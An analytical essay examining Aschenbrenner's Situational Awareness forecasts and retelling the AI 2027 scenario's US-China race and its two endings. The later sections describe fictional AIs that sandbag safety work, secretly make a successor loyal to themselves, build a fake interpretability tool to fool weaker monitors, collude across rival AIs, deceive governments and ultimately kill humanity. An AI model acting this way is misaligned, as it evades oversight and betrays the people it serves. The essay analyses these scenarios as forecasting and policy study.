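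*Situational Awareness* predicts that the algorithms will leak by mid-2026, but that the Project meant to protect them won't start until 2027 or 2028. It argues for starting earlier for this reason, but predicts that Washington won't. If both forecasts are right, the Project can protect only the weights and whatever researchers discover after it begins.

### Why a close race is the most dangerous

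The military half of the argument rests on the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but it lost the ground war in 100 hours to a coalition that was no larger. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would equal the 20- to 30-year gap between the coalition's weapons and Iraq's.

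The comparison with the 1991 Gulf War leaves out the time needed to build and test new weapons. The coalition already had its weapons and had trained with them, whereas a country that has only designed better ones must still produce them while its rival watches. Aschenbrenner answers that robot factories would soon make weapons in huge numbers. He also suggests that in a fast intelligence explosion a lead of months could be enough, because superhuman hacking and small drone swarms need little production. The hacking would then have to disable even the systems a military keeps off the internet. He notes that states have already infiltrated an atomic weapons programme that was cut off from outside networks. Disabling a whole military at once would be a far larger task.

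If a small lead can decide the outcome, a close race is the worst case, because only a country well ahead can keep its lead while stopping for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to check that its AI is safe.

Aschenbrenner also expects a close race to be militarily unstable. Each new weapon could upset deterrence before the other side had adapted to the last one. For a short period, the leader would have superintelligence but not yet the missile defences or drones to protect it, so its rival would have a strong reason to attack the datacentres immediately.

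Leopold Aschenbrenner distrusts AI treaties because, if a few months' lead is enough to win, a country that cheats could gain a decisive advantage. The United States and the Soviet Union could cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so a side that cheated by building a few hundred more would have gained nothing.

Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States build a lead so clear that China gives up the race. Washington would then promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China and others would stay out of the race and accept limits on how they use AI. He compares this to nuclear policy, in which the United States helped other countries with civilian nuclear power if they gave up the bomb.

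The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better precedent for an offer to weaker states than for one to China, because the Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons when the treaty was drawn up, and the treaty let it keep them. A closer precedent for an offer to the main rival from a position of strength is the Baruch Plan, which Stalin rejected.

The timing is also difficult. For the offer to work, China would have to believe that it had lost. It would be most likely to believe this when the American lead was about to become permanent, which would also be its last chance to strike. An American promise of non-interference might not reassure China, because nobody could enforce it once the United States was out of reach. Aschenbrenner mentions the risk of last-ditch Chinese sabotage and hopes that the offer will prevent it. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, make the threat of sabotage the basis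 of their strategy.

### Does the Project create the race it is meant to win?

Aschenbrenner says his main claim, that the Project will happen whether people like it or not, is a prediction and not a recommendation. Critics reject this on two grounds.

*An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* disputes this prediction, arguing that a reader can accept everything Aschenbrenner says about AI progress, and even that AI will be essential to military competition, without concluding that the state must take over the research. His own version of the Project narrows the disagreement. If defence contracts with private companies count, something like the Project is much more likely, but contracts alone would not bring the secrecy or the single chain of command he wants from it.

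Others think that predicting the Project helps to cause it. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that the essays are "performative", meaning that by presenting AI as a contest between nations, they make the dangerous world they describe more likely. It draws on work by Nathan Sears, who held that states in the twentieth century failed to remove plausible threats to human existence because they treated them as problems of national defence rather than dangers to everyone.

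Aschenbrenner could answer that progress in AI will alarm Beijing whatever Americans write. But he also thinks the Chinese leadership probably hadn't yet grasped what AGI would mean, and the extent of Chinese state support for AGI is still in dispute. It would be hard to hide Congress appropriating trillions of dollars and leading scientists moving to a guarded site, and these steps would be clearer evidence to Beijing than any essay that Washington expected AGI to decide the balance of power.

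Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make the most direct case against the Project in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They argue that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence also imply that the race is extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would let its owner dominate everyone else, a rival has strong reasons to go to war to stop another country from getting it. Racing also makes developers more likely to lose control of the AI, and a winner with that much power could undermine democracy at home. They conclude that the US and China face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

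Suppose, for illustration, that each country values mutual restraint at 3, a race between both at 1, and holding back while the other races at 0. The difference then depends on how much each country values racing while the other holds back.

If winning alone is worth 4, racing is better whatever the other country does, so no promise will last. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is close to how Aschenbrenner sees a treaty. If winning alone is worth only 2, because even a lone winner may lose control of its AI or be attacked, each country prefers restraint as long as it thinks the chance that the other will hold back too is above one half. Inspections could raise a country's confidence past that point. In the prisoner's dilemma, they could make restraint the better choice only if they came with a penalty for cheating.

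The dispute is therefore partly about misalignment. Aschenbrenner thinks a country with a lead of a year or two can make superintelligence safe, which makes winning alone more valuable to him. Katzke and Futerman's argument is strongest when the race is close, which he also considers the worst situation. He would respond by trying to get further ahead, while they would try to stop the race.

### Could a national project keep its secrets?

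Gladstone AI, an American company that advises on AI and national security, spent twelve months researching *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) and interviewed more than 100 specialists. It concluded that security "can't be bolted on later", since essential infrastructure takes years to build and chips can't be redesigned quickly. It also found that the work doesn't start because people find the cost of protecting superintelligence hard to justify while they ignore its military value. This agrees with Aschenbrenner's view that protecting weights takes years of preparation. It also makes the late start of his Project look worse, because a government that started in 2028 would inherit buildings and chips not designed to resist a foreign state.

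Security would also slow the work down. Aschenbrenner gives a 10% slowdown as an example and argues that working at 90% speed is better than losing everything to theft. According to *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, protection against the most capable states would slow research a lot, including safety research. With a 50% slowdown, a two-year lead would shrink by a year every two years, unless the rival slowed down too.

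The Project would also be better at protecting model weights than algorithmic ideas, although Aschenbrenner considers the theft of ideas the most likely way for China to keep up. RAND notes that a company can gather weights on a few secured servers, but that algorithmic insights also exist in documents, messages and people's heads. It estimates that algorithmic progress cut the compute needed for a given performance by about half every eight months, and warns that theft could save an adversary years of work. Aschenbrenner thinks the ideas are defensible because only dozens of people need to know the details of any one breakthrough, and he notes that trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour.

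Even if a project kept foreigners out, the people running it could still do harm. Gladstone AI wants controls like those on nuclear weapons, so that no single person or group can use superintelligence unchecked. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which followed an official US commission's call for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, proposes that Congress set up a board of technical experts with the power to block the training of new models. Aschenbrenner trusts American institutions to restrain the people in charge, but he notes that even the Vice President didn't know about the Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the new project's key officials.

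### The forecasts against events to late 2026

Aschenbrenner's forecasts about money and technology have been his most accurate. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked the forecasts against the evidence up to 21 May 2026 and judged most of the technical ones on track. Aschenbrenner also predicted that many trillions of dollars would go into chips, datacentres and power by 2030. Axios' *AI's $1 trillion risk keeps growing* (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs figure of $700 billion for the biggest technology companies' AI spending in 2026, double the year before, and estimates of over $1 trillion for 2027.

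Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote *Situational Awareness*, has a financial stake in its forecasts. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays, after OpenAI had fired him. He stands to gain if others come to share his view of AI, but he has also put money behind his forecasts. Neither fact settles whether the forecasts are right.

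Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, and Axios reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's was near $70 billion. Together that is well over $100 billion, though he had expected a single company to reach that figure. The forecast is no longer the clear miss it might have seemed in the spring.

His prediction of a leak is almost impossible to check, because a successful theft might stay secret for years. There is no public evidence that China stole the key algorithms by mid-2026. Chinese companies have also relied on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation needs no spies and is not among his three routes. He expected American companies to pull far ahead of the models that others publish openly, but estimates from spring 2026 put the best open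 Chinese models only three to six months behind.

Political events have matched the scenario least. Dubach found that the American companies had not merged, that Congress had not provided trillions and that Washington had loosened its export controls, whereas a government afraid of losing the race would tighten them. In October 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still competitors. Aschenbrenner placed the change of mood in 2026 or 2027 and the start of the Project as late as 2028, so neither forecast has failed yet, and AGI by 2027 is also still possible. But to meet his timetable, Washington would have to move from allowing more chip sales to China to running a secret wartime programme against it within about two years.

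## AI 2027: the story up to the decision to race or slow down

Aschenbrenner argued that the United States and China would end up in a race. *AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025, ten months after his essays, describes month by month what such a race might look like. To avoid singling out a real firm, it invents the leading American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. It puts the other American companies three to nine months behind OpenBrain. In reality, several companies were competing for the lead by early 2026, as AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) acknowledged.

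### Who wrote it, and how

Four people worked out the content of AI 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo had done scenario planning at OpenAI and had written the 2021 story about 2026. Eli Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Thomas Larsen had founded an advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean, who was finishing a degree at Harvard, specialised in forecasting chip production. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote their text in a livelier style.

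The authors rewrote the whole story many times and say they weren't aiming at any particular ending. They finished the race ending first, then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point.

They also drew on tabletop exercises. AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes a four-hour version for 8 to 14 players. The game opens in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that codes better than any human and China has stolen a copy. Every game has included cyberattacks. Some have included an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have escalated into a world war.

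The exercises can't show how likely a theft is, because play begins after one has happened. They are better evidence of how people might react, though the players the team mentions are AI researchers, congressional staffers and journalists, who may be poor guides to what Chinese leaders would do.

The team's medians were later than 2027, its most likely year for AGI. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. According to Astral Codex Ten, they kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Lifland's median for the first big milestone, an AI that can do all the coding of a company's best engineer, was 2030. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means roughly that the team saw a one-in-five chance of events moving at least this fast. Newspapers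 later confused the medians with the most likely year, and the team conceded in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* that it had not reported its original medians very prominently.

*AI 2027* is also less certain in its later parts. Up to the end of 2026 it mostly extends existing trends, and it calls April 2027 the last point at which the story is anywhere close to a robust prediction. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said he and his co-authors had tried to show what they thought most likely on the big questions, such as misalignment and government involvement, then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely.

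AI 2027 is more confident about the theft of a leading American model, because it doubts that any company's security will soon be good enough to stop China, though the February 2027 date is a detail. It is less confident about the August war plans and the October leak, which both come after April.

### The gap at each date

OpenBrain's models run from Agent-0 to Agent-4, and each is better at AI research than the one before. This is how far DeepCent trails at the main turning points:

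| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best model | How far behind DeepCent is | Compute | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | Agent-1 | About 6 months | China has about 12% of the world total | OpenBrain 1.5; no figure for DeepCent |
| February 2027, after the theft | Agent-2 | No figure; DeepCent has the same model | OpenBrain has twice as much as DeepCent | OpenBrain 3; no figure for DeepCent |
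| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 2 months | OpenBrain 20%, all US companies 70%, China 10% | OpenBrain 25, DeepCent 10 |
| September–October 2027 | Agent-4 | 2 months | No new figure | OpenBrain 50; no figure for DeepCent |

The story's 12% share for China was a reasonable starting point when it came out. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers 500 systems, gives China 15% of their total performance and the United States about 75%.

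The scenario's compute figures come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which estimates that China's four largest internet companies owned 9% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2024. Dean added half of the compute owned by countries other than China and the United States, because much of it was in Malaysia and Singapore and he thought Chinese firms were probably using it or smuggling it into China. That raised his estimate to 14%, so about a third of it depends on a guess about datacenters abroad.

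Dean expects China's total share of the world's compute to hold steady at about 13% through 2027. In this forecast, the portion China devotes to building AGI grows from 2 or 3% of the world's compute in late 2024 to 12% in late 2027, while the leading American company's share grows from 5% to 20%. China would keep up mainly by taking chips away from other uses, such as recommending videos and products online.

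### Mid-2026: China pools its chips

Between mid-2025 and mid-2026, China doubles its stock of AI chips to the equivalent of 3 million Nvidia H100s. Slightly more than half of the new supply comes from Huawei, 30% from smuggling and the rest from legal imports. But the rest of the world is buying chips too, and DeepCent remains about six months behind OpenBrain.

That gap might look too long because the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, only a month after OpenAI released the comparable o1. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors argue that release dates make the follower look closer than it is, since OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months and so had something about as good as R1 well before it released anything.

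China's General Secretary has until now preferred manufacturing to software companies, which he distrusts. Hawks in the Party tell him he can no longer ignore the race to AGI, and he gives in. He cannot quickly get many more chips, but he can decide who uses the ones China has. He orders the AI companies to share their research, and over the following year the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent. The state builds a huge, closely guarded datacenter at the Tianwan nuclear power plant and sends it more than 80% of new chips. Some Party members want to go further and blockade or invade Taiwan to remove the West's advantage in chips, but for now the leadership only discusses it.

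China pools its chips, but its algorithms still fall behind because its researchers have weaker AI to help them. The intelligence services therefore prepare to steal OpenBrain's model weights. They may get only one chance, so the leadership has to choose between stealing Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model.

A rough calculation shows why waiting is tempting. Suppose DeepCent would do research at its normal speed without a stolen model, 1.5 times that speed with Agent-1 and 3 times with Agent-2. If it steals Agent-1 in June 2026, it does four extra months' worth of research by the following February. If it waits and steals Agent-2 in February, it then does a month and a half more research each month than it would with Agent-1, and makes up for the delay in less than three months. But OpenBrain might improve its security first, leaving DeepCent with neither model.

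### February 2027: theft and retaliation

In early 2027 OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the White House and the Pentagon. The company wants to stay on good terms with the executive branch, the only body that could still stop it, because AI 2027 presents Congress and the courts as too slow. Officials care most about hacking. Agent-2 is only slightly worse than the best human hackers, and thousands of copies can work at once.

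When someone suggests nationalising OpenBrain, the President's advisers from the technology industry warn that this would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". He only adds stricter security terms to the company's military contract, which come too late to stop Chinese spies and hackers from stealing the Agent-2 weights.

The President has reason to respond quickly, because Chinese engineers need about a month to get the stolen model running almost as efficiently as it would in the United States, after which it will speed up DeepCent's research. He orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little immediate damage because 40% of China's AI compute is already inside the sealed-off site at Tianwan.

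Both governments then move forces around Taiwan to show that they are serious. AI 2027 doesn't explain why the US president chose cyberattacks over doing nothing or bombing the site. Presumably they were the strongest response he could order without killing anyone. Once the cyberattacks fail, any attempt to do more damage is likely to involve physical force, so Tianwan's defences protect the chips but also make the next step more dangerous.

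Washington's defensive measures work better. Soldiers and intelligence officers join OpenBrain's security team, and by May a theft of the same kind would take more than three months, long enough for somebody to notice. Researchers' ideas are harder to protect, because OpenBrain's staff still go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies. One spy still gets through, even though the government orders security clearances for everyone who works on the models and OpenBrain sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect politics and people who sympathise with AI safety. The company targets the last group because it fears they might become whistleblowers.

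DeepCent has caught up with OpenBrain's current model, but in March OpenBrain replaces it with Agent-3, which raises OpenBrain's multiplier to 4, and to 10 by June. In July OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version that still outperforms a typical OpenBrain employee. *AI 2027* measures progress by narrower milestones than AGI, chiefly AI that surpasses every human coder (March) and then every human AI researcher (August).

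### August 2027: both capitals plan for war

By August, officials in Washington can see that AI is doing most of the research that improves AI. They worry that a six-month lead could be enough to leave an opponent "blind and defenseless" against cyberattack, and that AI might undermine nuclear deterrence. AI is also deeply unpopular with voters. The President stays in the race anyway, because he thinks stopping would mean losing to China.

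The White House tightens export controls and wiretaps OpenBrain's employees, which exposes the last Chinese spy. It also prepares two plans in case the lead shrinks. The first would use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to take the datacenters of other American AI companies and give them to OpenBrain. That would raise OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20% to 50%, against DeepCent's 10%. The second is a Pentagon plan for physical attacks on Chinese datacenters, which the White House treats as a last resort.

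Beijing has worse options. It has lost its last spy, and the new export controls will probably widen its gap with the United States. Doves want to try another theft, perhaps by getting people inside an American datacenter. Hawks want to act against Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC produces more than 80% of American AI chips.

The hawks' plan would work slowly. In Dean's projection, the world's stock of AI chips grows by a factor of 2.25 a year, or about 7% a month. Cutting off TSMC would deprive the Americans of most of that growth, but OpenBrain would keep the chips it already had. With AI making its algorithmic research 25 times faster, it would do two years' worth in a month. A blockade would make more sense in a race that lasted years, but only an attack on the datacenters could stop OpenBrain in time.

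The other option is a treaty, which China wants. Its diplomats approach their American counterparts without success. American officials study the idea and note that large datacenters are hard to hide and that nuclear treaties offer a starting point, but they would rather try to increase their lead.

*AI 2027* spends only a few sentences on this refusal, although much of the later crisis follows from it. The figures in the story suggest a reason. Both governments expect the American lead to grow over the next six months, so an agreement to stop now would benefit Beijing and deprive Washington of a larger advantage. A deal would become attractive to Washington if it feared its own AI more than China's, but in August it doesn't, because OpenBrain has assured the President that its systems are fully obedient.

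### What a two-month gap means

In August, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain, with a research speed multiplier of 10 to OpenBrain's 25. If DeepCent would need two months at its current speed to reach OpenBrain's present position, the gap is 20 months of research at the ordinary human pace.

In the two months DeepCent needs to reach OpenBrain's current position, OpenBrain does another 50 months' worth of research. DeepCent, at its own speed, needs five months to do the same research. The gap has therefore grown from two months to five, although neither company has changed its speed.

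The calculation leaves out the half of progress that comes from more compute. AI 2027 assumes this half continues at its normal rate, so overall progress would be about 13 times the normal speed for OpenBrain and 5.5 times for DeepCent. The gap would still grow from two months to nearly five.

DeepCent's lag shrinks from six calendar months in 2026 to two in August 2027, but it more than doubles when measured in months of ordinary research. The 2026 lag equals at most nine such months, because the research multiplier is then no higher than 1.5, while the August 2027 lag equals 20. An analyst in Washington could therefore look at the calendar gap and fear that China is catching up, while one in Beijing could look at the research gap and fear that China is being left behind.

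The gap's growth from two months to five depends on DeepCent's multiplier staying at 10. If better models were all that mattered, the multiplier would rise to 25 once DeepCent's AI matched the one OpenBrain has now, and the gap would stay at about two months. AI 2027 attributes DeepCent's slower pace mainly to having less compute, so its multiplier would probably rise, but not all the way to 25. OpenBrain could also run out of easy discoveries. AI 2027 projects that by September OpenBrain will be close to the limits of its current type of model, which would let DeepCent catch up. Officials could not know in advance when that would happen, and neither government plans on it.

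### September and October 2027: the evidence against Agent-4

In September, OpenBrain builds Agent-4, and a single copy is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed, which raises the multiplier on algorithmic progress to 50, or about a year of progress every week. Agent-4 is misaligned because its training rewarded success at tasks far more than honesty, which the company could check only in narrow areas. Its goals are to keep doing research and gain influence, and it plans to design its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain.

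The race with China has made it harder for OpenBrain to deal with Agent-4. The company has put Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity, partly because it fears Chinese infiltration, so the system it most needs to watch also protects its network.

Two findings raise suspicion about Agent-4. Copies of Agent-4 get better at some safety research when Agent-3, which monitors it, adds random noise to them, as if they had been using some of their ability to do that work badly. Tools that read signs of a model's thoughts also show Agent-4 thinking about deception and AI takeover when its work gives it no reason to. Neither finding is proof, because the tools give false alarms and other changes to AI systems also improve results for no clear reason. AI 2027 calls it very plausible that nobody would have caught Agent-4, in which case OpenBrain would have had no decision to make.

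OpenBrain's safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent system, even if it is less capable. Company leaders are interested, but they fear that a pause could let China take the lead.

The story's figures make that fear look somewhat exaggerated. OpenBrain had reached a multiplier of 25 in August, presumably with Agent-3. If it went back to Agent-3 and kept it working on capabilities, it would still be moving faster than DeepCent had been that month. If Agent-3 worked only on safety, OpenBrain would stand still and DeepCent would catch up in about two months. The leaders therefore have options between full speed and a complete stop, though they would have to guess how fast DeepCent was speeding up.

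In October a whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress sends out subpoenas, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and China, Russia, India and Israel join in.

China has now called for restraint twice, but Washington has grounds to doubt its sincerity. Chinese and Russian propaganda bots have tried for years to turn Americans against AI, and they are helping to spread the anger over the memo. China would also benefit greatly from a pause that only the Americans obeyed. Washington cannot tell a real offer from an attempt to slow the US down unless it can check what is happening at Tianwan.

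The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but drops the idea after employees protest. Instead it sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The concerned researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is two months behind. They argue that slowing down would give up the lead unless the government also sabotaged the Chinese project, probably by bombing it, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. They consider both options extreme and unlikely.

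In August the White House ordered a plan for bombing and set the treaty aside, so in October it is better prepared for bombing than for a treaty. OpenBrain's chief executive claims to be neutral and suggests a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while the company continues at almost full speed. The committee has to vote, and its decision determines which of the two endings follows.

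## The race and slowdown endings of AI 2027

In both endings of *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee votes 6–4 on what to do with Agent-4. The majority votes to keep using it in the race ending and to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending. Two members changing their votes would reverse either decision.

### The race ending

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain edits its Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and lightly retrains Agent-4. The warning signs go away, but Agent-4's goals don't change. Its main job is now to design Agent-5, which it can secretly make loyal to itself, as it had planned. Its 300,000 copies work on this at 60 times human speed, while OpenBrain has about ten human alignment researchers and an army of weaker Agent-3 copies. Agent-4 can do most of the work openly, because research into making Agent-5 serve Agent-4 looks much like research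 into making it follow the Spec. Agent-4 hasn't worked out what it wants in the long run, so it gives Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4.

OpenBrain puts Agent-5 to work in November 2027. The company's monitoring of Agent-5 fails partly because Agent-5 is cheaper to run than Agent-3 or Agent-4, and OpenBrain finds it hard to justify paying more for a less capable monitor. The outdated Agent-2 therefore does most of the checking. Agent-5 also builds a fake tool for reading a model's thoughts. The tool gives accurate results in every test, then shows Agent-5's own thoughts as harmless.

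DeepCent is three months behind by then, and China's General Secretary asks for a pause. He fears that the United States could soon use AI to bring down his government, and Chinese safety researchers have frightened him with evidence that the AIs may be misaligned. He offers "unprecedented concessions", but the story never lists them, so a reader can't judge whether a sensible president would have accepted. Most Americans want talks, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees and turns the offer down. According to the story, people probably had a plausible chance of keeping control only until the end of December 2027, a few weeks after his refusal.

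In 2028 Agent-5 convinces American generals that China is using AI to build new drones, missiles and the means for a nuclear first strike. It promises that within months it can provide weapons to counter them. The Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. Both governments create special economic zones where AIs direct human workers through their phones, and by the end of the year these zones produce a million robots a month. *AI 2027* suggests weapons such as a few thousand undersea drones that would follow an enemy's nuclear submarines and attack them all at once. Submarines let a country strike back after losing its missiles on land, so these drones would give each government a real reason to fear the other. By 2029 both countries have filled up with new weapons because their leaders believed the AIs' warnings, whether or not those warnings were accurate at first.

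The Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, understands what Agent-5 is doing. Their goals differ, but they agree to support each other against the humans. In 2029 the two governments end the arms race on terms the AIs proposed, under which a single successor, Consensus-1, will replace the AIs of both countries. Consensus-1 has the goals of the two AIs that designed it, though people believe it will want America, China and everyone else to flourish. It waits for months while people enjoy new medicines and generous incomes. In mid-2030, when human settlements get in the way of its factories, it kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and its drones hunt down the survivors.

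### The slowdown ending

After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first but locks the memory that its half a million copies share. The copies then have to write to each other in English, and weaker models can read every message. OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside researchers, who isolate frozen copies of Agent-4 from one week earlier, two weeks earlier and so on, and ask each of them the same questions about its work. Because the copies can't coordinate a story, they contradict each other. The researchers conclude that Agent-4 had mostly learned how to read the inner workings of AI models, and had hidden this so that it could shape its successor. OpenBrain then shuts it down.

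In the slowdown ending, Agent-4 is replaced by Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can follow. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but anyone reading its reasoning would notice it plotting. It speeds up AI research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. OpenBrain therefore ends October with a weaker model than it had in September, and by December DeepCent has caught up.

The government makes up for this by getting OpenBrain more chips. In *AI 2027*, the President carries out the White House's August plan, using the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of the top five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%, five times China's share. The rest of America's compute, another 20% of the world total, is in small clusters, in critical uses or too hard to secure. The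 rival chief executives cooperate because they gain seats on the Oversight Committee, which now has five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the President. Some members fantasise about using the AIs to take over the world. To prevent plotting, the committee lets each member read all the members' exchanges with the AIs.

The fivefold advantage alarms Beijing. AIs now do all the AI research in both countries, so a brilliant human researcher can no longer make up for a shortage of chips. China wants a mutual slowdown and is considering war if it can't get one. In December 2027 diplomats discuss five options:

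- doing nothing
- going to war
- halting AI development
- merging the two projects into one
- setting up an international regulator, like the one for nuclear energy

The two countries have several ways to check that the other is complying. Spies could look for large training runs, though they might miss a well-hidden one. Inspectors could confirm that chips are off, which is the most reliable and most expensive check. A hidden cluster with 5% of the old compute would then do research at only about 5% of the old speed, but over a long period whichever country cheated better would gain the advantage. The countries could instead keep their chips running and attach monitoring devices that both had helped design. AI-powered lie detectors are another possibility, although politicians would resist them.

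The AIs seem confident that the monitoring devices could work. The talks fail anyway, because neither government wants to appear to give in, and neither trusts the technology as much as its engineers do. Washington tightens export controls and requires location tracking on all chips. The story doesn't explain why China, which was considering war if it couldn't get a slowdown, doesn't attack a datacenter or invade Taiwan.

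OpenBrain slowly pulls ahead again. In January 2028 it has Safer-2, an aligned model about as capable as the October version of Agent-4. In February Safer-3 speeds up AI research 200-fold, compared with 150-fold for China's DeepCent-1. American cyberattacks also slow Chinese progress by 40%. Chinese leaders suspect that DeepCent-1 is misaligned, as Agent-4 was, but they can't slow down without falling further behind. They choose a quick fix that doesn't seem to slow them down, but it fails.

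When American leaders ask Safer-3 how to proceed, it says they could hold back and let China overtake them, race until they could crush China, or make a deal. The President chooses the race under the slogan "We win, they lose", which *AI 2027* borrows from the investor Marc Andreessen. The President hopes China won't fight, and that if it does, the two countries can probably make a deal before the war turns nuclear. Safer-3 has warned him that a nuclear war is possible.

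At a summit in June 2028, American diplomats tell China that its new model, DeepCent-2, is probably misaligned, and offer to prove it if China hands over the weights. China suspects a trick and refuses. It runs some American-designed tests on its own computers and detects no problems, perhaps because DeepCent-2 has been running security there. Lie detectors wouldn't help either, because the Chinese wouldn't trust an American one and DeepCent-2 might have sabotaged a Chinese one.

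In July DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4, the first American superintelligence, and admits that it cares nothing for China and wants power, compute and endless research. The AIs divide the rights to space's resources roughly according to their strength, with most going to Safer-4 and the rest to DeepCent-2. DeepCent-2 also agrees to let the Americans overthrow the Chinese government in return for a few extra percent of those resources. The public then sees a peace treaty that gives both countries almost everything they want. Safer-4 tells the White House about the whole bargain, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the peace treaty.

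China's government falls around 2030. Pro-democracy protests spread, and AI systems sabotage the Communist Party's attempts to suppress them. Drones help carry out a bloodless coup, and democratic elections follow. Similar events happen elsewhere, and countries join a world government that has United Nations branding but is obviously under American control. *AI 2027* leaves open who ultimately controls the American AIs. The Oversight Committee might give up its power to Congress and eventually the public, or keep it indefinitely.

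### What the vote changes

Superintelligence arrives in December 2027 in the race ending and only about four months later, in April 2028, in the slowdown ending. OpenBrain uses that time to rebuild its AI, but the United States never stops competing with China. It makes up for the lost time by taking other American companies' chips, and once it has the lead again, it chooses to race.

In both endings, AIs negotiate the peace that people had failed to reach. In the slowdown ending, both governments accept a treaty in July 2028 that depends on special hardware, although they had rejected hardware monitoring the previous December. *AI 2027* attributes the change to the AIs' persuasive case for verification, unease about the speed of progress and public support for a deal. By then, leaders rely on AI advice for almost everything. This works well for the Americans because Safer-4 is honest with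 them, but DeepCent-2 deceives the Chinese government and brings about its ruin.

In both endings, China's AI is misaligned and the Chinese government does not survive. A Chinese official who believed the scenario would therefore have little reason to feel safer if the committee voted to slow down. The official might press for a treaty in 2027, while China still had something to bargain with, or argue for an attack before the American lead grew.

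The slowdown ending also needs a lot of luck. OpenBrain has to catch Agent-4, Agent-4 has to accept its shutdown, rival companies have to give up their chips, and the new training method has to work within about three months. *AI 2027* describes its assumptions about alignment as optimistic and calls the ending a best guess about how people might "muddle through".

The team thinks slowing down is a better choice than racing, but it recommends neither ending and doesn't endorse many of the decisions in either story. It says that Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be aiming for something like the slowdown ending. *AI 2027* adds in a note that most companies are arguably aiming for something closer to the race ending, except that they expect their AIs to be aligned from the start. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise the race ending as human extinction and the slowdown ending as an irreversible concentration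 of power. According to Axios, the team instead recommends a "verified slowdown" that spreads the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade.

### How the replacement chips enforce the treaty

In both endings, the treaty relies on Consensus-1, an AI that the American and Chinese AIs design together. They also design chips that can run only Consensus-1. In the slowdown ending, its highest priority is to enforce the treaty, whatever orders or retraining it receives later. Each country then replaces its old chips a few at a time while inspectors watch.

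In *AI 2027*, enforcing the treaty does not require finding every hidden chip. For example, if one country cheats when 30% of the chips in both countries are new ones that obey the treaty, it has to fight that 30% of its own infrastructure as well as everything its rival has. Once most chips are new, a country's own AIs would also search for any secret datacenters. A government therefore doesn't need to trust its rival, because if the rival cheated, the rival's own computers would enforce the treaty against it.

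That argument works best between equals, but in the slowdown ending the United States has five times as much compute as China. Suppose the United States has 50 units and China has 10, both replace their chips at the same rate, and compute is a fair measure of strength. The table compares the compute that still obeys a cheating government with the compute that would oppose it.

| Chips replaced in each country | If the United States cheats | If China cheats |
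|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 against 10 | 10 against 50 |
| 30% | 35 against 25 | 7 against 53 |
| 40% | 30 against 30 | 6 against 54 |
| 60% | 20 against 40 | 4 against 56 |

By this measure, the United States could win by cheating until 40% of the chips were new, while China never could. In the story, the new chips are still only "a significant minority" in October 2028, three months after the deal, so China may still be at risk. Replacing the most important chips first, as *AI 2027* suggests, would shorten the dangerous period. The United States could also replace 40% of its chips before China started, which would leave it with more than enough to deter China but no longer able to break the treaty easily. Nuclear weapons complicate the comparison, because a country with little compute might still be able to destroy a stronger rival's cities.

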